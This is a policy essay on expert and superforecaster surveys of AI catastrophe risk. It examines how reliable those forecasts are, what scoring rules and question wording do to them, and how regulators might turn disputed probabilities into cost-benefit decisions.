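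The 62% covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks, not just mass murder with an AI-designed weapon. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Many of these events would involve ordinary software used where errors are dangerous, and rules for the most capable models might do little to prevent them.

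The survey also asked about a global catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for this forecast under both slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
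| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Faster progress may not be what causes the difference between the columns, because panellists may have assumed that governments would also have regulated AI less in a world where it advanced rapidly.

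In their written reasons, some panellists said a catastrophe on this scale was unlikely because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to make governments impose protective rules. An official who used such a forecast as a reason not to act would undermine the assumption behind it.

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a comparable catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. AI's share was roughly 30% assuming slow progress.

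Some of the survey's other questions will resolve much sooner, including one on cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of these losses in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. The FBI publishes the figure every year, so this question can help establish the experts' track record, though skill at forecasting reported fraud may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes.

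The next survey, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports median forecasts of 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. The forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Median forecasts of life satisfaction hardly differed between scenarios. A regulator considering a measure that would slow AI down should see the forecasts of both risks and benefits, because both are larger with rapid progress.

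### Higher numbers from a Delphi study

Another large panel produced much more alarming figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. It defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm. The experts thought that, if AI development continues as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years. Assuming practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 above 5%.

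These figures are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but LEAP's experts implied only about 16% by 2031 for an event with a much lower death threshold.

The gap is partly due to the panels counting different things. The Delphi experts could include intangible harms and gradual ones, such as inequality, that are not events. They also judged 24 risks one at a time, and people who judge risks separately often give probabilities that add up to more than the probability they would give for at least one of them happening. A regulator can use such ratings to compare risks, but it shouldn't treat 10% as a forecast without asking the same experts how likely it is that any of the 24 happens.

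### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The institute ran its best-known study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. For questions about the distant future, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This rewards careful thought before the outcome is known, but it also rewards mistakes that all the forecasters share.

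The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2.13% from AI and 4% from nuclear weapons.

Despite this gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the threats. A regulator dividing its staff among risks may therefore not need to decide which group is right about extinction.

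About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were good at short-term geopolitical questions, but that skill may not help them judge a technology that does not exist yet. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are not current estimates.

### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

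By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
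| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single observation, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

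Overall, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. A regulator should therefore publish a simple extrapolation beside its panel's forecasts, as the Bank of England does when it checks its own forecasts.

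Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. This is the most important result for regulators, because it means they can't settle the argument about extinction by listening to whoever has the best record so far. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

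LEAP's members have made similar mistakes. In November and December 2025, they forecast the best score an AI model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so a few lucky answers could change the score a lot.

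LEAP's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which people had solved only one. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 10% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

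Some forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts were mostly close on five tests related to AI research. The forecasters were largely junior AI professionals who expected AI to match people by 2040, and they were forecasting only about a year ahead. Their success supports asking people close to the technology short-term questions about what models can do, but it is much weaker evidence that they can forecast harm.

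### Why the two groups stayed apart

The tournament's participants argued for months and had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their accuracy won't be checked soon. As evidence, they found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others would be.

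Other explanations are possible. One participating superforecaster complained that discussion was spread too thinly across 59 questions, and thought about half the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century. Many of the doubters saw recent progress as the latest of several waves of hype.

The institute ran a further study with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

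Again, neither group moved far towards the other. The participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, close the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The groups agreed more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or very low well-being.

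A regulator therefore can't count on the two groups agreeing after a few more years of evidence. It could still ask which unresolved questions would change its own decision if answered, since justifying an extra safety test may take much weaker evidence than changing someone's mind about extinction risk.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The institute's study of AI and biological weapons is the closest of these studies to a decision that a regulator might face. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* explains, 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answers under different assumptions included:

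| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row lower the risk almost to its original level. They include measures against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models. The screening would be legally required of companies that sell synthetic genetic material. An AI regulator usually has no authority over those companies, so it could not achieve the full reduction alone. Before deciding on a rule for AI developers, it should ask for a forecast in which only that rule changes.

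Most participants in the study expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025, months after the survey. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that the risk had risen fivefold.

However, a regulator should not simply replace 0.3% with 1.5%. An expert who sees a model pass a test they thought was years out of reach might decide that the risk has risen, or that the test measures danger less well than it seemed to. The only way to find out is to ask the experts again. Before the first survey, the regulator should arrange to keep the panel available and agree which test results will prompt a new round.

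### How fast the forecasts move

LEAP repeats some questions to see how its members' views change. In April and May 2026 it again asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among members who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed more than these averages. Of the experts and superforecasters together, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

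The same survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as a commercial system that beats the best professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's forecast as 2050. That date assumes that most LEAP members would agree AGI existed before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that AGI arrives by the median date gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance reaches 50% around 2057.

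AI models improved faster than the panel expected on a question about software. The testing organisation METR measures how long a software task, in hours of a human expert's time, a model can complete with 80% success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

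In late 2026, two smaller groups began to expect advanced AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

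These forecasts are far from LEAP's, though the events differ and the LEAP answers were about six months older. People who spend their careers writing about rapid AI progress are also more likely to expect it. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. In a survey that METR (2025) reported in August, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that AI would triple the growth rate of effective computing power for AI by 2029. If the lab estimate is right, that survey may also be out of date.

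LEAP has not yet repeated enough questions to run the test central banks use to check whether forecasters react too slowly. But in its early misses on AI capabilities, as in the tournament's, forecasters mostly expected too little progress. Until there are more results, officials should treat the panel's median date for a capability as more likely to be too late than too early, and should check when the panel gave it.

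### What happens when the wording is wrong

The institute asked LEAP members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the description that best matched what had happened. The average answer was 23%. When the institute introduced LEAP in November 2025, it incorrectly described this as the average expert giving a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows that the two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. The institute scored answers by squared error, so the panellist's best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. With squared-error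 scoring and the same assumptions about how members choose, a panellist who answered 23% would have believed that rapid progress had only a 4% chance.

Nobody knows how many panellists answered the question as it was worded. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The descriptions of the three scenarios ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. The institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

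The institute chose its wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, which makes a forecast of what the panel will say easier to score. Its researchers also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. But newspapers and officials would be especially likely to quote a probability of rapid progress.

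Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, also objected that the slowest of the three scenarios already assumed considerable progress, such as household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario matched the views of panellists who expected less, and the choices may have pulled their answers upwards. A co-author of the survey report replied that the wording "best matching" also covered slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

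Wording matters even more for very small probabilities. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute that asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Experts may be less easily swayed, but a regulator asking about rare catastrophes should ask a random half of its panel for a percentage and the other half for a "1 in X" figure before it uses either answer.

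For contested outcomes, titotal suggests asking panellists what they believe separately from questions that can be scored. The organisers would first ask how likely rapid progress is, then how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and finally what share of members would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. They could score the second and third answers in 2030, and officials would have the first in the meantime.

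## Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe can justify regulation

The groups in the previous section put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 anywhere from 0.12% to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on numbers like these, especially rules that restrict AI development. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for companies.

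### Reasons that citizens can examine

A government that restricts people because of a probability has to explain that probability, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. A prediction about a horse race needs no explanation because anyone can ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle matters most when a rule places a heavy burden on a few. Their example is a limit on releasing models openly, which would make the people and companies who benefit from open models give them up because of a speculative risk.

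In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: counting similar past events, deducing the probability from a theory, or relying on personal judgement backed by a good record. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Taken literally, the principle would rule out too much. Reasonable scientists dispute how fast the Antarctic ice could collapse, yet coastal planners allow for sea levels that only some of those scientists expect. A more workable version would require governments to publish reasons that citizens can check and dispute. A survey median without reasons would not meet this requirement, but a panel could meet it by publishing its individual forecasts, the arguments for them and the findings that would change them. Narayanan and Kapoor partly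 agree. They praise the 2022 persuasion tournament for its transparency and leave officials to judge whether a forecaster's explanation is good enough, but they want officials to ignore surveys that only combine researchers' guesses.

### Past events and theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Choosing the class always involves some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for geopolitical events. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows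 whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% probability of landing heads, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the forecaster knows. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to put the chance of disaster at 50%. Most people find that absurd because they do know something, for instance that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), risk scientists also often recommend such subjective probabilities when knowledge is limited.

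Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they object that the AI numbers are unreliable. Alexander's best argument doesn't answer that objection. He points out that an oil trader would do better with a top forecasting team's estimate of a 17% chance of an impeachment than with a guess. That is true because the team has a record on similar questions, and nobody has such a record for extinction.

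The reference-class objection is much weaker for the harms that current laws name. Criminals have carried out billion-dollar cyberattacks, and terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons. A forecaster can start from those cases and use judgement to adjust for what a new model adds.

Theory can sometimes replace past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the asteroid extrapolation, and the estimate doesn't address loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum*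 (2025), a survey of AI dangers that takes existential risk seriously, reports that there is no standard method for calculating the probability.

Forecasters can make their reasoning easier to inspect by breaking a risk into steps. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous capability reaches the public, then a 20% chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, a 10% chance that the attacker obtains the materials and a 20% chance that the attack kills more than 50 people. The chance of all four happening is 0.2%. Citizens can then argue about each step, which partly meets the demand for reasons. But a second panellist who thinks each step is twice as likely gets 3.2%, sixteen times as much, and the breakdown helps people find where the two disagree without settling who is right.

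### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good past scores don't excuse forecasters from explaining their estimates, because scores can't be used to tell whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

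This calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. Their scores then vary mostly because of which questions each one got and how those turned out, and this variation is much larger than the tiny difference in skill. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated only the order of magnitude. Filling in the constants for the logarithmic rule raises the requirement to about two billion forecasts each.

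Tournaments, however, usually give everyone the same questions. F and G then get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, and the noise from those questions cancels out. Write ε for G's floor of 1%, and consider a question whose true probability p is below it. If the event doesn't happen, F's penalty is smaller than G's by about ε − p. If it does happen, F's penalty is larger by ln(ε/p). F's average advantage per question, counting all the questions on which the two agree, is therefore

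∫₀^ε [(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)] dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

The variance of the advantage comes almost entirely from the rare occasions when the event happens:

∫₀^ε p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4

The standard deviation is the square root, ε/2. After N questions, F leads by Nε²/4 on average, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the average lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

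Nε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2, so N = (3.29/ε)² ≈ 10.8/ε²

For a floor of 1%, that is about 108,000 questions. The same method gives about 81,000 for the Brier rule, instead of a trillion.

Only one in a hundred of those questions has a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't help distinguish the two forecasters. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the average advantage and the variance would both be ε/4, and N would fall to 10.8/ε, or about 1,100.

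| Questions | Number needed under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, any probability | About 2 billion each |
| Same for both, any probability | About 108,000 |
| Same for both, all below 1% | About 1,100 |

The last two figures are slightly too low because the bell-curve approximation is rough when only about five of the rare events would happen. An exact calculation gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,100 rare questions, and F needs nearly 1,400 for a 95% chance. Gross exaggeration can be detected with fewer questions. If G gives a 1% chance to events that practically never happen, 300 independent questions will probably pass without a single event, and there would be only a 5% chance of that if G were right.

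Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that exaggeration of this kind is empirically undetectable. A well-designed set of questions could expose it within a few years, but no existing track record does. The American intelligence tournaments that identified the superforecasters asked a little over 400 questions in four years, and the organisers chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers did this deliberately, to help analysts with questions that would resolve soon. Tetlock and his colleagues also concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody has measured how fast.

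The calculation also makes the method look more effective than it would be in practice. It assumes that F knows every true probability, whereas real forecasters make errors that would blur the comparison. It also assumes that the questions are independent, but many about cyberattacks wouldn't be, because one software flaw can affect hundreds of organisations at once. Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 0.01% would take about 108,000 rare questions.

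A good score on rare events in general would not show skill at forecasting human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe an accurate election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. A regulator could use a thousand questions about rare outages, leaks and attacks to decide whose estimates of similar incidents to trust, but it couldn't use the results to judge forecasts of an event with no similar cases.

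### Whether the estimates run high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with others who believe the same. They write that a high estimate has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who worry about AI. In most fields, such biases would show up when events contradicted the forecasts, but forecasts of extinction are never corrected this way.

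The evidence is mixed on whether probabilities of AI catastrophe can justify regulation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research by Field showing that experts disagree about AI risk partly because some are more familiar with the main safety arguments than others. That could mean that the arguments persuade people who read them, or that people who are already worried are more likely to read them. The panels in the previous section mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't mean they also underestimated the harm it would cause.

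Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why forecasts might be too low. They consider this fair because people who cite high estimates to justify restricting freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule is defensible in a debate about restrictions, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high. A regulator that corrected only for upward bias would end up with a biased estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic scoring rule rewards high answers, because a forecast of zero for an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. They say a forecaster unsure between two figures should report the higher one, which is not quite right. If the forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, reporting the average, 0.505%, gives the best expected score. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that the median may better match what people mean by a true belief.

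The concern that people handle tiny probabilities badly is harder to dismiss. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that people give such risks too much weight when a question draws attention to them and otherwise ignore them. They propose that forecasters practise on simulated worlds and break events into steps. They also reject scoring rules that would punish underestimates of extinction more than overestimates, because forecasters would then stop reporting what they believe.

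### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring, the method behind the tournament's long-range forecasts, gives forecasters a reason to work hard on questions that won't resolve for decades. The organisers split proven forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even for a question about 2100.

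Forecasters can be rewarded for predicting each other's answers, in the hope that the easiest way to predict careful people is to work out the right answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows when this holds, using an example in which three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and each win a prize if all three answers match. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three give the same answer, whichever it is, they all win and nobody gains by changing. But if the other two know that one forecaster always does the serious work, and all three believe that serious work leads to the same figure, the only stable outcome is that all three do the work.

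Both conditions can fail, and Karger and colleagues list four ways in which forecasters might depart from the truth:

- They may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias.
- They may ignore private information that the other team lacks. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.
- They may be lazy, so the organisers should reward good written reasons too.
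- They may collude with a friend on the other team, which anonymity makes harder.

The first experiment tested the method on questions that resolved within a month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to conventional scoring, to reciprocal scoring against a panel of superforecasters, or to a group whose accuracy didn't affect their pay. On the main measure, where lower is better, reciprocal scoring did about as well as conventional scoring, with a median of −0.52 against −0.53, while the third group's median was −0.34. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than conventional scoring on a second measure that used people's whole ranges.

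In the second experiment, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated in 2020 how 13 policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. The two teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median estimate for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast 110,000 deaths, and about 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Forecasters who agree on which policies work best can still badly misjudge the size of the threat. Seven of the 19 who answered a later survey also said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the differences were small.

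The two teams may also have agreed because they read the same work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* raises this possibility, since anyone who looked into the question would have found the same leading study. AI extinction has no leading study, but it does have published medians. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future forecasters to start from the 2022 tournament's figures and adjust them a little. The range of forecasts might then narrow without anyone having learned anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth when there is so little evidence to find, and if it doesn't, reciprocal scoring rewards only agreement.

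Expert forecasting is more promising for estimating what a policy would do. Ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead, though. Someone who expects governments to mandate masks only in a severe pandemic may forecast more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they believe masks save lives. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking for a baseline forecast, then a second in which the policy starts immediately and nothing else changes at first. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that AI has a baseline without safety measures, since companies make their models controllable partly to sell them. A regulator can use current practice as the baseline instead.

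### The estimate behind doing nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They add that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Several readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it.

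Deciding not to regulate also relies on an estimate of probability. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion and could prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if it would lower the chance of the catastrophe by less than 0.1 percentage points. Tetlock and colleagues make a similar point against Nassim Taleb and his coauthors, who favour precaution over forecasting for extreme risks. Tetlock's group argues that deciding which worst-case stories to take seriously requires a judgement of probability, and that without one, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology.

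Officials don't have to trust a published probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify anything. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today means an expected loss of more than 80 million lives, while a 0.01% chance means about 800,000. Both would support large spending, but only the first might seem to support stopping AI development, and nobody can show which probability is closer to the truth. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* takes the opposite view, calling for urgent precautions even if there is only a 1% chance that, within a decade, someone develops technology humanity might not survive. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and better forecasts wouldn't resolve it.

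Tetlock and colleagues would have forecasters distinguish real dangers from false ones as accurately as they can, and have officials decide how many false alarms to accept. Their model implies that forecasters with roughly the skill of superforecasters on ordinary geopolitical questions would raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases if they caught half of the real dangers. Catching 84% of the dangers would raise the false alarm rate to 50%, and catching 99% would raise it to 90%. Forecasters are probably less skilled at predicting rare events, so catching nearly all of those would mean an even higher false alarm rate. Officials who want that much protection should say so openly instead of citing a high probability as though it were enough to justify regulation.

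Narayanan and Kapoor accept some forecasts, because forecasters can build a record on AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, and lower-stakes policies need less elaborate public justification. The wording of the question still matters. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which the question defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to guide policy. They would rather forecast changes in the labour market or military spending on AI, though these are harder to define precisely.

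Their later work moves further from prediction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself and propose resilience, the ability to adapt to unexpected harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* contrasts this with "the false comfort of prediction". The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the first essay, lists four kinds of resilience policy, including those that protect democratic institutions, those that build the technical and legal means of defence, and those that would help however AI develops.

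Measures of the fourth kind assume that AI stays under human control, so whether to rely on them depends on how likely AI is to stay under control. A regulator that prefers these measures has therefore already made the sort of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. It should write down that estimate and its reasons, and judge them by the standard it would apply to a forecaster who wanted restrictions.

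## Turning a forecast into a regulatory decision

Once a panel has given its probability, an official has to decide whether it is high enough to justify a rule. That depends on what the rule costs, how bad the harm would be and how much the rule would reduce the risk. If a rule costs C, the harm would cost L, and the rule removes a share r of the probability p, it pays on average when

r × p × L > C, or p > C/(r × L)

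This is a version of the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to work out when a chance of frost justifies gritting the roads.

Suppose restricting a model's release would cost $10 billion, mainly because people and companies would lose the use of it. The restriction would halve the probability of a harm that would cost $1 trillion. Its expected benefit then exceeds its cost if the probability of harm without the restriction is above 10/(0.5 × 1,000), or 2%.

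The invented five-person panel had a median of 1% and an arithmetic mean of 7.3%. An official who uses the median should allow the release, because the restriction would prevent only $5 billion of expected harm. An official who uses the mean should restrict it, because the expected harm prevented is $36.5 billion. The results for each panellist's own estimate are:

| Estimate | Expected harm prevented | Net gain from restricting |
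|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | −$9.5 billion |
| 0.4% | $2 billion | −$8 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | −$5 billion |
| 5% | $25 billion | +$15 billion |
| 30% | $150 billion | +$140 billion |
| Average | $36.5 billion | +$26.5 billion |

Expected harm is proportional to probability, so averaging the net gains across forecasters gives the same answer as using the mean forecast. But three of the five forecasters think the restriction would be a mistake, and if the 30% forecaster is excluded, it would lose $1.9 billion on average.

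The claim that the restriction halves the risk is also a forecast. If the risk is 7.3%, the restriction has to remove at least 14% of that risk to pay for itself. It might remove less if a rival were about to release an equally capable model. An official who thinks a catastrophe is worse than its cost in dollars should raise L.

### When the probability is in dispute

An official who has no basis for weighting the panellists, equally or otherwise, can keep the whole set of estimates and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Both options get worse as the probability rises, so the worst case is always the highest estimate. Here that is 30%, at which the expected cost is $160 billion with the restriction and $300 billion without it, so the official restricts the model. Under this rule, a single estimate above 2% is enough to justify the restriction, even if a hundred other panellists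 say 0.01%.

The result also depends on which uncertainties the official includes. Suppose some economists think the restriction could cost $200 billion by delaying medical research. The worst case with the restriction is then $350 billion, and the same rule favours releasing the model. Officials could get the answer they want by choosing which worst cases to count.

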